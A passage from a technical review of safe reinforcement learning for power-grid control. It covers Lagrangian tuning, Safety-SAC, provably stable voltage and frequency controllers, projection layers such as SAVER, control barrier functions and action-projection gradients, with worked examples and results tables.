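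Continuous actions alone don't make a grid easy to control. PPO survived much longer on the 14-bus grid with switching (0.74) than with continuous redispatch (0.17). The transmission task also includes 54 on-off decisions, so its actions aren't all continuous. Switching might still make multipliers harder to tune, because one switch can redirect power across the whole network, while a small change in generation has a small effect.

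Poor tuning is difficult to rule out. Pan and colleagues set the multiplier's learning rate to 0.005 on the transmission task and to 0.00002 on the 33-bus task, a factor of 250. Marchesini and colleagues list the settings they searched for each algorithm, but don't include the multiplier's learning rate. The multiplier has no effect if it rises too slowly, and if it rises too fast, its penalty can outweigh the reward before the policy has learned to keep the grid running.

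Tuning also depends on computing power. RL2Grid's controllers trained on ordinary processors with a limit of 48 hours per run. PowerZooJax runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor, and PPO completed 20 million steps, or more than a thousand years of simulated days, in under nine minutes. Training takes more computation when several controllers share a grid, as they do in practice. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark for switching and redispatch with multiple controllers. According to Pan and colleagues, training and testing its standard algorithms took about 120,000 processor hours, which makes it hard to try many multiplier settings.

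The differences in reward and simulator are probably the main explanation, since they are large and would push the results in the observed directions. Two missing experiments would help settle this: PPO with a fixed overload penalty on the transmission task, and PPO-Lagrangian with the idle rule on the 14-bus grid.

### Turning hard limits into a second objective

Switching is where multipliers did worst, and a later study tried a softer treatment of the limits there. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, start from hard limits on line flows and voltages at every step. They argue that a hard limit tells a learning program only whether it passed or failed, not how to improve. So they replace the limits with a second objective,

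$$J_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\alpha_v C^v_t + \alpha_l C^l_t\big),$$

where $C^v_t$ is the fraction of buses with a voltage out of range at step $t$, $C^l_t$ is the fraction of lines overloaded, and the two weights are fixed. The program then tries to minimise this along with its operating objective.

This gives the program partial credit for fixing some overloads, because three overloaded lines now score worse than one. The new signal still jumps at each line's limit, although Zhang and colleagues call it smooth. On their 36-bus grid, which has 59 lines, a line adds nothing at 99% of its limit and 1/59 at either 101% or 200%. The limits are also no longer hard, because an overload that improves the operating objective enough will improve the combined objective too.

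Their algorithm, Safety-SAC, is meant to bring a limit back. A second critic estimates the future safety cost of each action, $Q_c$, and the policy pays a penalty proportional to

$$\max(0,\; Q_c - \epsilon_c).$$

With the published settings, this penalty is always zero, because a function keeps the critic's output between 0 and 1 and the threshold $\epsilon_c$ is 1. The multiplier also depends on how far the output exceeds the threshold, so it stays at its starting value. If the code matches the paper, safety can influence the policy only through the network that summarises the state of the grid, which both critics help train.

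The weights are also inconsistent. In training, Zhang and colleagues give voltage violations a weight of 0.9 and overloads 0.1, but they reverse these weights in the safety score they use to compare the methods.

The results are consistent with a weak or indirect effect. Zhang and colleagues added Safety-SAC to ACE, an existing method in which a language model suggests actions during training. They also tested their full method, in which a language model reviews low-reward steps and proposes a different switch. The simulator runs the proposed switch, and the program learns from the result. The trained policy runs without the language model.

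| Method | 36-bus: steps survived | 36-bus: steps with an overload | 118-bus: steps survived | 118-bus: steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 518 | 2.49% | 92 | 1.03% |
| ACE | 619 | 1.38% | 190 | 0.85% |
| ACE with Safety-SAC | 684 | 1.50% | 271 | 0.49% |
| Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 357 | 0.42% |
| Physics-guided rule | 514 | 0.45% | 69 | 0.94% |

Adding Safety-SAC to ACE increased overloads slightly on the 36-bus grid and reduced them on the 118-bus grid. Voltage violations also rose on the smaller grid, from 2.5% to 3.7% of steps, and fell on the larger one, from 6.8% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety critic is more useful when there are more actions to choose from, but chance is at least as good an explanation because the penalty never switches on.

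The full method survived longest on both grids. Its improvement over ACE with Safety-SAC must come from the corrected examples, since the algorithms are otherwise the same. The improvement is therefore evidence that better training data helps, not that the second objective does. The full method also raised training time from about 5 hours to 35.

Overload rates are hard to compare when controllers keep the grid running for different lengths of time, because a collapsed grid has no further overloads. The physics-guided rule, which simulates a few candidate switches one step ahead during training and learns from the best, had the lowest overload rate on the 36-bus grid but kept it running only half as long as the full method. On the 118-bus grid, the best policy lasted only 357 five-minute steps, or about 30 hours.

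## Voltage and frequency controllers built to be stable

The Lagrangian grid controllers had to learn their limits from experience, and researchers could judge the result only by running them. On local networks, voltage responds almost linearly to the devices that control it, so engineers can work out in advance which controllers are stable and restrict the search to those. Every policy tried during training is then stable, without a budget, multiplier or minimum number of episodes. However, stability guarantees only that voltage settles, not that it settles within its limits.

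### Why solar power raises voltage

A feeder is a branching line that carries power from a substation to customers, and its voltage normally falls along the way. When rooftop panels produce more than customers use, power flows back towards the substation, and voltage at the customers' end rises above the substation's. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) gives the usual limit as 5%, so a 110-volt supply should stay between 104.5 and 115.5 volts.

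Mechanical equipment such as tap-changing transformers reacts too slowly to correct the voltage changes caused by a passing cloud. Inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, are much faster. An inverter can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by injecting some. Most feeders have no real-time communication, so each inverter has to act on the voltage it measures at its own bus.

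The standard linear model of a feeder is

$$v = \mathbf{1} + Rp + Xq,$$

where $v$ lists the bus voltages as fractions of nominal, $p$ the active power fed in at each bus and $q$ the reactive power. The matrices $R$ and $X$ depend on the resistance and reactance of the lines. Take a feeder with two controlled buses, which share one stretch of line and then branch apart, and suppose

$$R = X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

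If each bus feeds in 0.2 units of solar power, both voltages rise by $0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06$, to 1.06, which is above the band.

### The control law and its stability condition

At each step, every inverter measures its voltage deviation $e_i = v_i - 1$ and changes its reactive power by an amount that depends on it:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t - u(e_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_{t+1} = e_t - X\,u(e_t)$$

while the solar output stays constant. The function $u_i$ is the controller at bus $i$, and it is what the program learns. A controller that reacts too strongly overshoots, and because its neighbours are correcting the same voltage at the same time, the overshoot can grow at every step.

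An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the system stays near it after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and always falling. Here a suitable choice is

$$V(e) = e^\top X^{-1} e.$$

Suppose each $u_i$ passes through zero and its slope is always above 0 and below some limit $k_i$. Then $u_i(e_i) = s_i e_i$ for some number $s_i$ between 0 and $k_i$, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the controller's curve. Put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $S$, so that $u = Se$. Substituting the control law into $V$ gives

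$$V(e_{t+1}) - V(e_t) = -2e^\top S e + e^\top S X S e = -u^\top\big(2S^{-1} - X\big)u.$$

The first term in the middle expression is the benefit of correcting the voltage, and the second is the cost of overshooting. The change is negative for every nonzero deviation if $2S^{-1} - X$ is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top(2S^{-1} - X)u > 0$ for every nonzero $u$. That holds whenever

$$0 \prec \operatorname{diag}(k_1, \dots, k_N) \prec 2X^{-1},$$

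where $A \prec B$ means that $B - A$ is positive definite. Cui and colleagues derive the same condition from eigenvalues and claim stability only near the equilibrium. In the linear model, the argument above works from any starting voltage.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to give every bus the same slope limit, $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}(X)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. In the two-bus example, the eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.1, so the limit is $2/0.3 \approx 6.67$. If both voltages start at 1.06 and both controllers are linear with slope $s$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - 0.3s$.

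| Slope | Multiplier per step | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.060 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.060 | 0.970 | 1.015 | 0.993 |
| 6.67 | −1 | 1.060 | 0.940 | 1.060 | 0.940 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 1.060 | 0.916 | 1.118 | 0.835 |

Equal limits can be stricter than necessary. If bus 2 keeps its slope below 3, bus 1 can go up to about 9. Cui and colleagues therefore choose the limits that maximise the product of all the $k_i$, with optional weights for more important buses. In their own small example, the uniform limit is about 2.0 at both buses, while maximising the product gives about 7.3 at one and 1.5 at the other, which nearly triples the set of slopes the program can search.

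### A network that can't learn an unstable controller

The program now needs a neural network whose slope always stays between 0 and $k_i$. Cui and colleagues use a stacked-ReLU network, which adds up simple hinge functions. For positive deviations it computes

$$u(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \max(0,\, e - d_j), \qquad 0 = d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_m,$$

and a mirror-image sum handles negative ones. Each hinge is flat until $e$ reaches $d_j$ and then rises or falls in a straight line. Between the third and fourth breakpoints, for example, three hinges are active and the slope is $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$.

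The weights $w_j$ can be negative, so an ordinary gradient step on them could produce a downward slope. The program can instead train the slopes of the pieces, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, and compute the weights as $w_1 = \sigma_1$ and $w_j = \sigma_j - \sigma_{j-1}$. If each slope is $k_i$ times a sigmoid, whose value is always strictly between 0 and 1, the controller meets the stability condition for any values of the parameters inside the sigmoids.

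With slopes of 2, 6 and 4 and breakpoints at 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the weights are 2, 4 and −2. A deviation of 0.06 produces a correction of $0.04 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.26$. This controller has a lower slope near the target than further away, which a straight line can't have.

Training uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that scores each action by the total cost of its episode. Each bus updates its own network from its own voltages and costs. No theorem shows that these separate updates lead to a good joint policy, although they converged in the experiments. Stability doesn't depend on how good the learned policy is, so a badly trained controller wastes reactive power or corrects voltage slowly, but it doesn't set off growing oscillations.

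Changing the controller during operation is also safe in this model, because the same function $V$ falls under every allowed controller. In general, switching back and forth between two stable controllers can make a system unstable.

### Voltage experiments

Cui and colleagues tested the method on a 33-bus feeder with a cost that summed voltage deviations and a small penalty for control effort. A neural network trained without the slope condition produced large voltage oscillations. They show only one such controller, so the test establishes that this can happen but not how often. The average cost was 0.44 for the best linear controller, 0.38 for the stable network with a uniform slope limit, and 0.36 with the optimised limits. Most of the 18% reduction from the linear controller's cost therefore came from making the controller nonlinear, and the rest came from the larger search space that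 the optimised limits allowed.

*Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, by Dong and Cui (2026), goes back to linear controllers but lets them keep learning on the live feeder. Normally, the gradient of a network-wide cost depends on every bus. Dong and Cui prove that in the linear model, with constant solar output and load, each bus can compute its own part of the gradient exactly from its own voltage record. For the shortest horizon, with $\lambda_i$ a penalty on large slopes, it is

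$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i} = -2\,e_{0,i}\,e_{1,i} + \lambda_i k_i.$$

If the deviation has the same sign at two successive steps, the correction was too weak and the update tends to raise the slope. If the sign flips, the controller overshot and the update lowers the slope.

They also bound the voltage while this learning goes on and solar output varies. If changes in active power shift the voltages by at most $r$ per step, measured as the length of the vector of shifts, then in the long run

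$$\|e\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(X)}{\lambda_{\min}(X)}}\;\frac{r}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho < 1$ is the slowest rate at which any allowed controller shrinks the deviation. With both slopes at 5 in the two-bus example, $\rho = 0.5$. Shifts of 0.01 per step then give a bound of 0.035, which is inside the 5% band, but shifts of 0.02 give 0.069, which is not.

Over 30 simulated days on the 33-bus feeder, learning the slopes instead of keeping them at their starting values cut the time outside the band from 20.8 minutes a day to 0.9 and the average cost by 41%. Dong and Cui tested only this one set of fixed slopes. The learned slopes rose when load increased in the afternoon, so higher fixed slopes might have achieved some of the same improvement. The method requires at least a rough estimate of $X$ to set slope limits below $2X^{-1}$, although they describe it as needing no network model.

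### Frequency control by the same device

Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Conventional generators respond with droop control, which changes output in proportion to the frequency deviation. Inverters can follow almost any curve, so Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, trained a curve for each bus. Their model is the swing equation:

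$$M_i \dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

At bus $i$, $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation, $\theta_i$ is the phase angle, $M_i$ is the inertia and $D_i$ is the natural damping. $p_i$ is the net power fed in, the sum is the power flowing out to other buses, and $u_i$ is how much the inverter cuts its output.

The Lyapunov function is mostly the kinetic energy of the generators plus the potential energy stored in the angle differences. Leaving out a small correction term, it changes at the rate

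$$\dot V = -\sum_i D_i(\omega_i - \omega^*)^2 - \sum_i (\omega_i - \omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i) - u_i(\omega^*)\big),$$

where $\omega^*$ is the frequency deviation at which the system settles. If every $u_i$ is increasing, both factors in the second sum have the same sign, so the controller can only add damping. A stacked-ReLU network with non-negative slopes guarantees this for every parameter value.

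The slope has no upper limit, because the model runs in continuous time and a correction can't overshoot between steps. An inverter that measures and acts at intervals would need such a limit. The condition also doesn't involve the line parameters, so the guarantee still holds after network changes that would invalidate a voltage controller's slope limits.

Cui and colleagues' proof covers the system only while the phase angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. Their claim that the system recovers from any state within this limit is too strong, because two generators with equal angles but very different speeds will soon be more than 90 degrees apart.

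Cui and colleagues trained two neural network controllers on the 39-bus grid, one built to be stable and one unconstrained. The training loss converged for both, but in later simulations the unconstrained controller produced large and growing swings. They attribute this to the limited number of trajectories seen in training. Each trajectory also lasted only two simulated seconds, which is a short time for a slow instability to show up.

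The stable network's loss was about 11% lower than that of the best linear droop. It was trained by differentiating through the simulator's equations, which requires a model. This took about a quarter as long as training the same network with REINFORCE and gave about 5% lower loss. Both methods produced stable controllers. The tests used a more detailed generator model than the proof does, which is some evidence that the result holds beyond the proof's simpler model.

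Droop control stops the fall in frequency but doesn't bring it back to 50 or 60 hertz. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, add a variable at each bus that accumulates the frequency deviation over time, and train an increasing function of that variable. The variable can stop changing only when frequency is back to its nominal value and every bus has the same marginal cost of providing power. Neighbouring buses have to communicate to compare marginal costs. The analysis assumes lines without resistance and constant voltages, as is common for transmission grids.

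### Inverter limits and communication

The slope condition for voltage assumes that an inverter can keep adding reactive power for as long as the deviation lasts. Real inverters have a maximum. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, build the maximum in by changing the control law to

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \epsilon\,\big(\phi(v_t) - q_t\big).$$

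Each inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards a target $\phi_i(v_i)$, which never rises with voltage and always lies within the inverter's capacity. A weighted average of two allowed values is allowed too, so $q$ never leaves its range. The target curve can be as steep as the program likes, provided that

$$\epsilon < \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{2}{(\|X\|L + 1)^2}\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope at any bus and $\|X\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. On a 37-bus feeder this limit came to 0.37. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the reactive power settled, and with $\epsilon = 1$ it did not.

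The program learned the target curves by imitating the solutions of an optimiser with data from the whole network, not by policy gradient. Depending on how the objective weighted voltage against line losses, its value was 1% to 64% above the optimum with the learned controllers and 8% to 200% above it with linear droop. When the objective included only losses, linear droop was worse than no control.

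A local controller can't do much better than this, because the same voltage at one bus may call for different actions depending on what is happening elsewhere. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, let inverters use their neighbours' voltages as well. Previously, each controller had to be monotone by itself. The new condition applies only to the total:

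$$\sum_i \big(\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v')\big)\,(v_i - v_i') \le 0 \quad \text{for all voltages } v, v'.$$

One inverter may therefore raise its output as its own voltage rises, if other inverters compensate. The proof uses the same function $V$, measured from the equilibrium, and again requires $\epsilon$ to be small enough.

The program trains one convex function for each group of inverters that can all communicate with each other, and every inverter follows the downhill gradient of its group's function. This satisfies the condition automatically because the gradient of a convex function always meets it, apart from the sign. Input-convex neural networks, whose structure forces the output to be convex, serve the same purpose here as stacked ReLUs do for a single bus.

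Yuan and colleagues tested this on a 49-bus model of the University of California, San Diego campus grid with 13 solar inverters, using one day of data that was not in the training set. The controller was again trained by imitation.

| Controller | Voltage cost | Loss cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.06 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| No communication | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Five separate groups | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
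| Two overlapping groups | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| All 13 communicate | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Optimiser with full information | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Local control alone removed two thirds of the original cost, and full communication lowered the cost by 9% compared with no communication. Measurement errors of 1% made almost no difference. The remaining gap to the optimiser is large, partly because the inverters have no measurements from the buses without solar panels and partly because monotonicity rules out some good responses.

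The practical version also clips each inverter's output to its capacity, but the stability analysis doesn't account for this clipping. A purely local controller stays monotone when clipped, but when inverters react to each other's voltages, clipping one can remove compensation that the others rely on.

### Stable voltages outside the band

A falling Lyapunov function doesn't guarantee that every bus stays within its voltage limits as the system settles. In the two-bus example, slopes of 8 at bus 1 and 3 at bus 2 meet the stability condition. Suppose bus 1 starts at 1.048 and bus 2 at 0.952, both within the band. After one step, $V$ has fallen by 61%, but bus 2 has dropped to 0.942 because bus 1 absorbed reactive power to lower its own voltage. Both voltages are back in the band at the next step. Yuan and colleagues list voltage limits during such transients as future work, and Dong and Cui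 list hard voltage limits.

Voltage can also settle outside its limits. Suppose stronger sun would raise both buses to 1.09, and each inverter can absorb at most 0.1 units of reactive power. Together the inverters can lower the voltages by only 0.03, so even a perfect controller leaves them at 1.06. Larger inverters don't always solve this. With a target curve of slope 2, the voltages settle at 1.056 however large the inverters are, because the target for absorption shrinks as the voltage falls. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that a purely local controller may settle outside the limits even when some other setting would satisfy them. Their own controller settled slightly outside the limits when trained only to reduce losses.

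The slope limit is also only as accurate as the matrix $X$. A slope of 5 is safe in the example, but if the operator reconfigures the feeder so that every entry of $X$ grows by half, the limit drops from 6.67 to 4.44, and the same controller multiplies a shared deviation by −1.25 at each step. Setting the slope somewhat below the limit protects against moderate errors in $X$. The linear model is also an approximation, and stability in it implies stability on the real, nonlinear feeder only near the equilibrium. The experiments on the 37-bus feeder, the campus grid and Dong and Cui's 33-bus feeder used nonlinear power-flow equations and still produced good results.

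Delayed voltage readings lower the slope limit for stability. If each inverter acts on a reading that is one step old, the deviation follows $e_{t+1} = e_t - XSe_{t-1}$. With equal slopes, this is stable only for slopes below $1/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, or 3.33 in the example, which is half the limit without delay. The stability result from Yuan and colleagues in the 2025 paper doesn't rule out an oscillation caused by delay. They prove that bounded errors cause only bounded deviations, and they count communication delay among those errors, but the error from a delay grows with the oscillation.

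### SAVER, a controller that aims for the band itself

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, put the voltage limits directly into the controller. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy proposes a set of reactive power outputs, $\pi_\theta(s)$. Before any inverter acts, a projection layer solves

$$\min_q \tfrac{1}{2}\|q - \pi_\theta(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{\min} \le \mathbf{1} + Rp + Xq \le v_{\max}.$$

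If the proposal keeps every predicted voltage within the band, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it picks the nearest outputs that do. Finding them means solving a quadratic programme, which standard solvers do quickly. The layer works with most learning algorithms. It operates during training as well as afterwards, so the learning program doesn't have to break the limits to learn about them.

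In the two-bus example with strong sun, suppose the policy proposes doing nothing, which would leave both buses at 1.09. The layer makes each inverter absorb 0.133 units, which brings the predicted voltages to 1.05 in one step. The projection stops at the edge of the band, so it leaves no margin for error. If the true $X$ is 10% smaller than the assumed one, the voltages end up at 1.054. If the inverters can absorb only 0.1 units each, the projection problem has no solution.

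Chen and colleagues trained SAVER on a 13-bus feeder with a 5% band and a decision every six seconds. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

| Controller | Voltages outside the band | Average reactive power (kVAR) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.96% | 1.97 | 9 ms |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.82% | 1.54 | 9 ms |
| With the projection layer | 0.01% | 1.83 | 19 ms |

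The layer removed almost all the violations and easily met the six-second deadline, but it used 19% more reactive power. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining violations either to errors in the linear model or to cases where the inverters couldn't bring every voltage into the band. The 14,420 test steps cover only one day, so they provide little evidence about unusual weather or loads. The violation rates also come only from testing, so the claim of safety during training depends on the linear model.

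SAVER doesn't guarantee that voltage settles. A policy that swings voltage between 0.96 and 1.04 passes the projection at every step, although the swings would harm customers and equipment. SAVER also needs much more information than a local controller, because $R$, $X$ and the present power at every bus must all be gathered in one place within seconds. Operators can estimate the two matrices from past measurements, but Chen and colleagues leave open how much to narrow the voltage band to allow for errors in those estimates.

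## Projecting actions onto equipment and network limits

SAVER's projection layer is one example of a safety filter for continuous actions. The policy proposes an action $u$ in state $s$, and the filter returns the nearest action in the allowed set $A(s)$:

$$\Phi(s,u) = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - u\|^2.$$

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the set of allowed actions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Only one allowed action is then nearest to the proposed action. On-off decisions, such as disconnecting a power line, don't form a convex set, so they need another kind of check, such as simulating each switch.

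### A formula for one limit

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety layer meant to let programs learn on physical equipment, such as a data centre's cooling system, without ever breaking a limit. The layer learns a linear model from logs of past operation, then corrects each action with a formula, so it needs no solver.

The formula is easy to derive. Let $c$ be the present value of the limited quantity and $C$ its limit, and suppose the model predicts a next value of $c + g^\top a$. If the proposal $u$ would break the limit, the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there is along $g$. So $a = u - \lambda g$, and substituting this into $c + g^\top a = C$ gives

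$$a = u - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{c + g^\top u - C}{g^\top g}\Big).$$

Suppose a line is at 90% of its limit. Each extra megawatt from generator 1 adds 0.4 percentage points to its loading, and each from generator 2 adds 0.2. The policy proposes raising their output by 30 and 20 MW, which would bring the line to 106%. The formula reduces the increases to 18 and 14 MW, which bring it to 100%. It cuts generator 1's increase more because generator 1 has more effect on the line.

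Dalal and colleagues had no violations in their simulated physics tasks, while reward shaping failed to prevent them. But the formula is exact only when one limit matters at a time, since relieving one line can overload another. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier voltage projection worked only when a single bus reached its limit. SAVER handles all the buses together.

### Extending the limit over time

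The safety layer checks only one step ahead, so the states it allows may not be persistently feasible. Suppose a battery holds 6 MWh at four in the afternoon, and an operator will need 2 MW from it from six to eight to keep a line within its limit. A filter that checks only that the battery isn't empty would let the policy sell all the stored energy before six.

A control barrier function prevents this. It is a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative only in states the operator is willing to be in, and the filter allows an action only if

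$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Applying the condition repeatedly gives $h(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t h(s_0)$, so $h$ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is $\dot h \ge -\kappa h$ for some positive $\kappa$. This condition rules out actions that violate it, whereas the barrier rewards for load shedding only penalize bad states.

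For the battery, let $h$ be the stored energy minus the 4 MWh needed for the evening, and suppose $h$ starts at 2 MWh. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy can sell at most 1 MWh in the first half hour, 0.5 MWh in the next and 0.25 MWh in the one after, so it never draws on the evening reserve. With $\alpha = 1$, it could sell the whole surplus at once. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves more room for error but also blocks some harmless sales. The condition is a single linear inequality in the action, so the closed-form correction still applies.

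Finding $h$ is hard because every state with $h \ge 0$ must have an available action that satisfies the condition. The battery can always satisfy it by doing nothing, but it is not obvious that a network can, because its voltages and flows all depend on each other. Markgraf and colleagues also look ahead, allowing only actions after which some policy can always keep the system within its limits. Their experiments use robust control invariant sets, which are sets of states within which a controller can keep the system despite disturbances.

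### An inverter at its capacity

An inverter's active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ share one capacity. With a capacity of 1, the limit is $P^2 + Q^2 \le 1$, so the allowed values lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. A request of 0.8 for each exceeds this limit, because $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$.

The nearest allowed point is about 0.71 for both active and reactive power. If the operator prefers to keep active power, which customers pay for, the filter can hold it at 0.8 and cut reactive power to 0.6. That action is further from the request but may be worth more. Which point is nearest depends on how the engineer weights active power against reactive power, and the equal weights in the usual formula have no economic meaning.

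A third option is the ray mask. Its simplest form shrinks every request towards a safe central point, just enough for the largest possible request to fit. The table shows all three options for requests of up to 1 in each direction, with active power listed first.

| Request | Nearest point | Active power held | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.57 |
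| 0.8, 1.0 | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.78 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The nearest-point filter gives the same result for the second and fourth requests. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Holding active power fixed gives the same result for the requests in the second and third rows. The ray mask keeps all four requests distinct, but it changes the first one, which was already safe.

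### How the gradient passes through

Aliasing matters because the policy learns from differences between actions. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the gradient has to pass through it. For a policy $u = \pi_\theta(s)$ without noise, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \tfrac{\partial \Phi}{\partial u}\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big], \qquad a = \Phi(s,u).$$

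Inside the circle, the middle factor is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Outside it, for the nearest-point filter, it is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\Big(I - \frac{uu^\top}{\|u\|^2}\Big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -0.44 \\ -0.44 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{at } u = (0.8,\, 0.8).$$

Suppose the critic's gradient is $(0, 1)$, which points toward more reactive power. The filter turns this into $(-0.44, 0.44)$, which correctly trades active power for reactive power along the edge of the circle. If the gradient is instead $(-1, -1)$, toward less of both, the filter turns it into zero, and the policy gets no signal to move inside the circle, where the best action lies.

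If the action is a single number, such as one battery's output, no gradient passes through the filter while it is active. With more actions, each additional limit that binds generally removes another direction from the gradient. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a nearest-point filter can leave training stuck indefinitely for this reason. The ray mask avoids the problem because its matrix has full rank.

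The alternative is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter changes it without the policy observing the change, and the critic learns the return that follows from the proposal. This leaves the learning algorithm and any theorems about it unchanged. Proposals that the filter maps to the same action earn the same return, so the critic should assign them equal values, but because it is an approximation, it rarely does so exactly.

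Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value functions of the two designs coincide under mild assumptions, so the designs differ only in how well they learn. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. When both designs were suitably corrected, the one with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other across a range of tasks. Their theory covers methods derived directly from the policy gradient theorem, but not PPO or soft actor-critic.

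The usual correction is to penalize the distance between the proposed action and the filtered one. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - \Phi(s,u)\|^2$ is $u - \Phi(s,u)$, which is $(0.09, 0.09)$ in the example. This is the component that the projection removed, so reducing the penalty moves the proposed action back towards the circle. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier studies found that proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none, including on real quadrotors.

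#### Policies that depend on the filter

Without a penalty, training does not discourage requests far outside the limits. A request of 8 and 8 produces the same action and return as 0.8 and 0.8. Training can therefore produce a policy that is safe only while the filter works. If the filter fails or someone switches it off, the raw requests reach the equipment.

A penalty makes the policy less likely to rely on the filter but does not rule it out, and if the penalty is too heavy, the policy will avoid the edge of the allowed set even when the best actions lie there. Engineers can measure this reliance by recording how often and how far the filter changes actions, and by running the policy in a simulator without the filter. A violation rate measured only with the filter on doesn't show whether the policy has learned the limits or ignores them.

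### Soft open points on the 123-bus feeder

Neighbouring feeders often meet at a switch that operators normally leave open. A soft open point replaces the switch with two power-electronic converters connected back to back. It can move active power between the feeders and supply or absorb reactive power at each end.

Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, control a type that can also move power between phases, for example from phase b of one feeder to phase a of the other. This evens out the load across the three phases, which reduces energy losses and motor overheating. They placed three such devices on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network, each with its own policy that chooses an action every three minutes. The reward favours equal power in the three phases at the substation, voltages near nominal and phase angles 120 degrees apart.

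#### Device limits by construction

Each converter has a circular capacity limit like the inverter's. The two ends must also balance, because whatever one end delivers, the other must draw, plus losses. With everything as a fraction of capacity, the condition is

$$p_1 + p_2 + \Gamma\Big(\sqrt{p_1^2 + q_1^2} + \sqrt{p_2^2 + q_2^2}\Big) = 0, \qquad \Gamma = 0.02.$$

The method Hussain and colleagues call a projection scales active power at the first end to fit the remaining capacity, rather than finding the nearest allowed action. The policy outputs the reactive power at both ends and a number between −1 and 1, which is multiplied by the first end's remaining capacity, $\sqrt{1 - q_1^2}$, to give its active power. For example, if the reactive power and the multiplier are both 0.8, then $q_1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. No output can exceed the capacity at the first end. Different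 outputs also give different actions, so the gradient doesn't vanish at the limit as it does in a nearest-point projection, although it weakens as outputs approach their extremes.

The program then finds $p_2$ by solving a quadratic equation. If $q_2 = 0.3$, the second end draws 0.51, of which 0.48 reaches the first end and 0.03 is lost. If $q_2 = 0.9$, the second end would have to draw 0.52 but has room for only 0.44. A correction routine then cuts $p_1$ to 0.40 and $q_2$ to 0.81, after which the second end draws 0.43. In this case, cutting $p_1$ alone would have been enough, so the routine reduces reactive power more than necessary.

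The correction uses explicit formulas, so it is fast to compute and differentiable except where the routine switches branches. Hussain and colleagues do not prove that the corrected values always satisfy both conditions, and they describe no fallback for values that violate either one.

#### Voltage limits by learning

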